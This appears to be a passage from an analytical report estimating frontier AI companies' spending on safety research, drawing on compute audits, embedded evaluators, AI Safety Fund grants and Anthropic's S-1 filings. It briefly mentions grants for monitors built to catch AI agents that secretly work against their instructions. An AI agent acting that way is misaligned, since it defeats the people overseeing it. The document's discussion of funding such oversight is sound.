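The random sample is a fairly strong check that takes little effort. If a company had mislabelled a tenth of its non-capabilities compute, a sample of 30 would include at least one mislabelled project 96% of the time. If it had mislabelled only a fiftieth, the chance would be 45%. Both figures assume that the descriptions are honest and that readers can recognise capabilities work. To discourage lying, Dean and Larsen want companies to publish through channels where false statements are punished. They would start with the safety framework that California's SB 53 law requires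 and later move to financial disclosures.

Dean and Larsen don't think the basic version of the proposal would work against a company determined to cheat. The company could run capabilities research on somebody else's chips, or label it as safety research. They argue that additional auditing measures could limit the error to about 6%, even under heavy pressure to cheat, but they are not very confident in any detail of the proposal.

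An error of that size might be tolerable for enforcing a cap on capabilities but far too large for measuring safety. If the error is six percentage points of a company's compute, a reported 19% for capabilities could be 25%, still far below 64%, but a reported 4% for safety research could be zero. If the error is 6% of each category, the same 4% would be accurate to within a quarter of a percentage point. An auditor would need this second kind of accuracy to verify safety's share.

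Some outside evaluators already work inside two of the companies. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to that of employees. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). Each assessor works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

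The evaluators at Anthropic are well placed to check the 6% figure. Anthropic plans to give embedded evaluators access to internal systems and data comparable to what its own risk teams have, and their tasks include monitoring "key metrics such as the ones in this piece." METR has already independently assessed how much Anthropic's research sped up. According to Tadepalli, METR attributed 80% of the speedup to AI, but Tadepalli argues that AI's part is less than half once growth in research compute is taken into account. Settling a dispute like this requires the same records of compute use that an audit of safety's share would need.

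For such an audit, the evaluators would need more than access to people and documents. They would have to match the job logs against the chips Anthropic actually runs, which is closer to accounting than to testing models. They would also have to judge for themselves which mixed-purpose projects count as safety, which safety researchers are better qualified to do than accountants. The assessors at OpenAI could do the same only if their agreed scope included compute records, and OpenAI would first have to publish a breakdown for them to check.

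## Putting a dollar figure on safety work, inside the companies and in grants

The clearest public figure for company spending on safety research is for grants to outsiders. On 25 October 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the AI Safety Fund, which started with more than $10 million and pays independent researchers to study the risks of advanced models. The four companies are the founding members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety.

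### The AI Safety Fund

Only part of the $10 million came from companies. OpenAI's *Frontier Model Forum updates* (2023) named four philanthropic partners: the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. A footnote added that the Packard Foundation intended to contribute but had not yet formally committed the money. The announcement did not break the total down by contributor. If the four companies and four philanthropic partners had all given the same amount, the companies would have paid $5 million in total, or $1.25 million each, but the actual split may be very different.

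Neither the 2023 announcement of the fund nor the Frontier Model Forum's current page about it, *AI Safety Fund*, lists Meta as a contributor.

The fund grew partly out of a pledge the companies made at the White House earlier in 2023 to help outsiders find and report weaknesses in their systems. They described the fund as an important part of keeping that pledge. Its main purpose was therefore to pay for new ways of testing models, including red-teaming, in which people deliberately probe a system for harmful abilities. The Meridian Institute, a nonprofit, would run the fund. An advisory committee would support it and would include both independent experts and experts from AI companies, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund*.

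The first grants came in April 2024 and went to researchers Meridian had invited to apply, for work on evaluations, red-teaming and benchmarks. Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants* gave neither the number of grants nor the amount. It said the fund would pay only for research on deployed versions of models, which excludes work on models a company has not yet released.

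The second round was an open competition. In late 2024, the fund asked for proposals on biosecurity, cybersecurity, AI agent evaluation, and synthetic content, and received more than 100. On 11 December 2025, Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* named 11 recipients, who received more than $5 million in total, or roughly $450,000 each on average. Apollo Research is building monitors meant to catch AI agents that secretly work against their instructions. The monitors use only what an agent does and writes. SecureBio is testing whether agents can carry out tasks that would enable large-scale harm. Morgan State University is comparing how well people do cybersecurity work with and without AI tools. The agents that applicants proposed to test were out of date before the money was announced, so a year was a long wait for this kind of research.

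Meridian said in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Forum has managed the fund directly since then. The Forum plans to spend the remaining money on narrow projects that address urgent bottlenecks, but its announcements don't state how much remains. If the fund had exactly $10 million and the second round took exactly $5 million, the other $5 million would be split among the first round, running costs and unspent money.

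The AI Safety Fund's total also leaves out whatever each company gives to outside researchers on its own. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, Anthropic recorded $2 billion of non-cash charges that quarter for a programme that matches its employees' donations. The charge covers donations of every kind, so it can't be counted as safety spending, but some of the money may go to AI safety organisations. If 1% did, that would be $20 million, twice the size of the fund.

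### What the financial filings show

Anthropic's plan to sell shares to the public has produced the most detailed accounts of any independent AI lab. The company filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which US law requires before such a sale, with the Securities and Exchange Commission on 26 October. The cover page describes the company's legal form as "consistent with our commitment" to AI safety and responsibility. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 17 November, repeats this wording and offers 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each.

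Compute and infrastructure cost Anthropic $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $2.334 billion a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). In the third quarter alone, the figure was $9.9 billion, or 58% of revenue, according to the Chinese business site TMTPost's *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%* (2026). At that rate, the AI Safety Fund's entire $10 million would pay for a little over two hours of Anthropic's computing.

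Neither Nolan nor EconoTimes reports a figure for safety. This is unsurprising, because US accounting rules require companies to disclose their research and development spending but not to break it down by purpose, and Anthropic treats its compute as one interchangeable pool.

Safety does appear in the filings as a risk. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports new text in the first amendment about Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for managing dangerous capabilities. The company now expects that it "may imminently meet" the policy's definition of research dramatically accelerated by AI. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the prospectus plays down Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety because the company wants to sound as normal as possible. If he is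 right, the lack of disclosure about safety spending is poor evidence that the spending is small, because a company would not boast about it to prospective shareholders.

A chart by the trade magazine R&D World puts Anthropic's research and development spending at $9.74 billion for the first half of 2026, above the figures it shows for drug companies such as Merck and Eli Lilly. Anthropic had revenue of $16.286 billion and an operating loss of $693 million in those six months, so its operating costs were $16.979 billion. Research and compute together add up to $18.685 billion, which is $1.7 billion more than its operating costs, so the two categories must overlap and at least $1.7 billion of the compute must have gone to research. The true amount is higher, because Anthropic also spent money on sales, lawyers and other things outside research and compute.

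Two other numbers in the filings are easy to misuse. Anthropic's net loss for the first half was $80.7 billion, but $72.4 billion of that came from revaluing notes and similar instruments as the company's value rose. It has also signed commitments worth about $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. The payments are due over many years and include the cost of serving customers, so six per cent of the total would not be a meaningful estimate of its safety budget.

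Alphabet and Meta also file accounts, but their group-wide research totals don't show what Google DeepMind or Meta Superintelligence Labs spends. The labs' compute is also hard to isolate because it comes from their parent companies, and Epoch AI is not sure how much of DeepMind's computing and research supports Google's main business. Google also rents chips to Anthropic, so some of Alphabet's data-centre spending supports computing for a rival's models.

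OpenAI has not published a prospectus, but its audited accounts for 2025 leaked and the *Financial Times* verified them, according to *Anthropic, Adding It Up* by capefearadvisors. The accounts show revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, close to half of which went to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest supplier of compute. This fits the $16.3 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud computing that year, a figure Epoch AI uses in its modelling. None of these totals shows how much of the computing was for research, let alone for safety.

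### Adding salaries and compute

With no safety budget to read off, an estimate has to have two parts:

safety spending ≈ (safety staff × cost per head) + (safety's share of research compute × cost of research compute)

Cost per head is what one employee costs the company in a year, including pay, shares and overheads.

To use invented round numbers, a company with 100 safety researchers who each cost $1 million a year spends $0.1 billion a year on them. If it also spends $10 billion a year on research compute and uses 6% of that for safety, it spends another $0.6 billion, so compute makes up six-sevenths of its safety spending. Doubling the staff would raise the total from $0.7 billion to $0.8 billion, while doubling the share of compute would raise it to $1.3 billion. Spending on safety staff and safety compute would be equal only if the company's research compute cost about $1.7 billion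 a year. Anthropic must have spent at least that much on research compute in six months.

Debates about how many safety researchers a company employs can therefore also leave out most of its safety spending. The formula excludes grants, security and safeguards.

### An estimate for Anthropic

Anthropic is the only one of the four companies for which every term can be filled in, though some only roughly.

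McAleese's 2025 staff count was 40 people. One of his readers thought the true total for the field might be up to twice his figure, so 80 is the high estimate.

The cost per employee has to be inferred. Nolan puts Anthropic's adjusted profit, which excludes share-based pay and the donation charges, at 15% of third-quarter revenue, or about $2.5 billion. The company's ordinary operating result was a loss of nearly $0.6 billion. The donation programme accounts for $2 billion of the $3.1 billion difference, which leaves roughly $1.1 billion of share-based pay for the quarter, or $4.4 billion a year. That would be $2.2 million each for 2,000 employees or $0.9 million each for 5,000, though these staff numbers are only illustrative. Salaries and overheads are extra. A total of $1 million to $3 million per person seems reasonable, although safety researchers may cost more or less than the average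 employee.

Research compute is the hardest cost to estimate. The overlap in the first-half accounts sets a floor of $1.7 billion for six months, or $3.4 billion a year. The ceiling is the whole compute bill at its third-quarter rate, $39.6 billion a year. Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* gives a similar figure for the whole bill, close to $40 billion.

The true figure must lie well inside those limits. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic spent about $6.8 billion on compute in 2025, most of it on research and training. Serving customers has probably taken a larger share since then. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Anthropic’s S-1*, calculates that Anthropic spent $2.51 on compute for every dollar of revenue in early 2025 and only 48 cents by the second quarter of 2026. The middle column below is based on an informed guess that half of the compute is for research.

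For safety's share, all three columns use the 6% that Anthropic estimated for one week in July 2026, as EconoTimes reported.

| Anthropic, per year | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety staff | 40 | 60 | 80 |
| Cost per head | $1 million | $2 million | $3 million |
| **Cost of staff** | $0.04 billion | $0.12 billion | $0.24 billion |
| Cost of research compute | $3.4 billion | $19.8 billion | $39.6 billion |
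| Safety's share of it | 6% | 6% | 6% |
| **Cost of safety compute** | $0.2 billion | $1.2 billion | $2.4 billion |
| **Total** | $0.24 billion | $1.3 billion | $2.6 billion |

The high column can't be right because it leaves Anthropic no compute for its customers, and the low column leaves it no money for a sales department. The most defensible estimate is about $1 billion a year for safety research alone, at mid-2026 prices.

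A cruder method gives about the same figure. If safety took 6% of all research and development spending, rather than just 6% of the compute, it would have cost about $0.6 billion in the first half of the year, or $1.2 billion annually. The agreement is partly luck, because the two methods use different periods and the second assumes that safety work has the same mix of people and chips as the rest of the company's research.

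Research compute accounts for $2.2 billion of the $2.4 billion difference between the low and high totals. Errors in the headcount matter much less. If McAleese missed nine out of every ten safety researchers and Anthropic really has 400 of them, they would cost $0.8 billion at $2 million each, which is still less than the cost of compute in the middle column.

The 6% share is also a concern because it excludes mixed-purpose work. Each additional percentage point adds about $0.2 billion in the middle column.

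Dollar estimates of safety compute also depend on the price a company pays for it. Anthropic's third-quarter bill included $5 billion of compute rented under short-term commitments, which it told investors costs significantly more than compute under its multi-year deals. If the premium was 100%, the quarter's compute would have cost $7.4 billion at the long-term price instead of $9.9 billion, and the middle figure for safety compute would fall from $1.2 billion to $0.9 billion for the same experiments. A rise in a company's dollar spending from one year to the next would therefore be weak evidence that it was doing more safety research, unless the company also said how many chips the money bought.

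Applying Anthropic's 6% to the other three companies would be a mistake. For OpenAI, 6% of the $16.3 billion it spent on compute in 2025 would be about $1 billion, and 1%, the low end of what *The New Yorker* reported for the Superalignment team, would be $0.16 billion. Neither figure is an estimate of OpenAI's safety spending, because both treat the whole computing bill as research and use a share from another company or another year. The same calculation isn't possible for Google DeepMind or Meta, because neither the safety share nor the cost of the lab's research compute is public.
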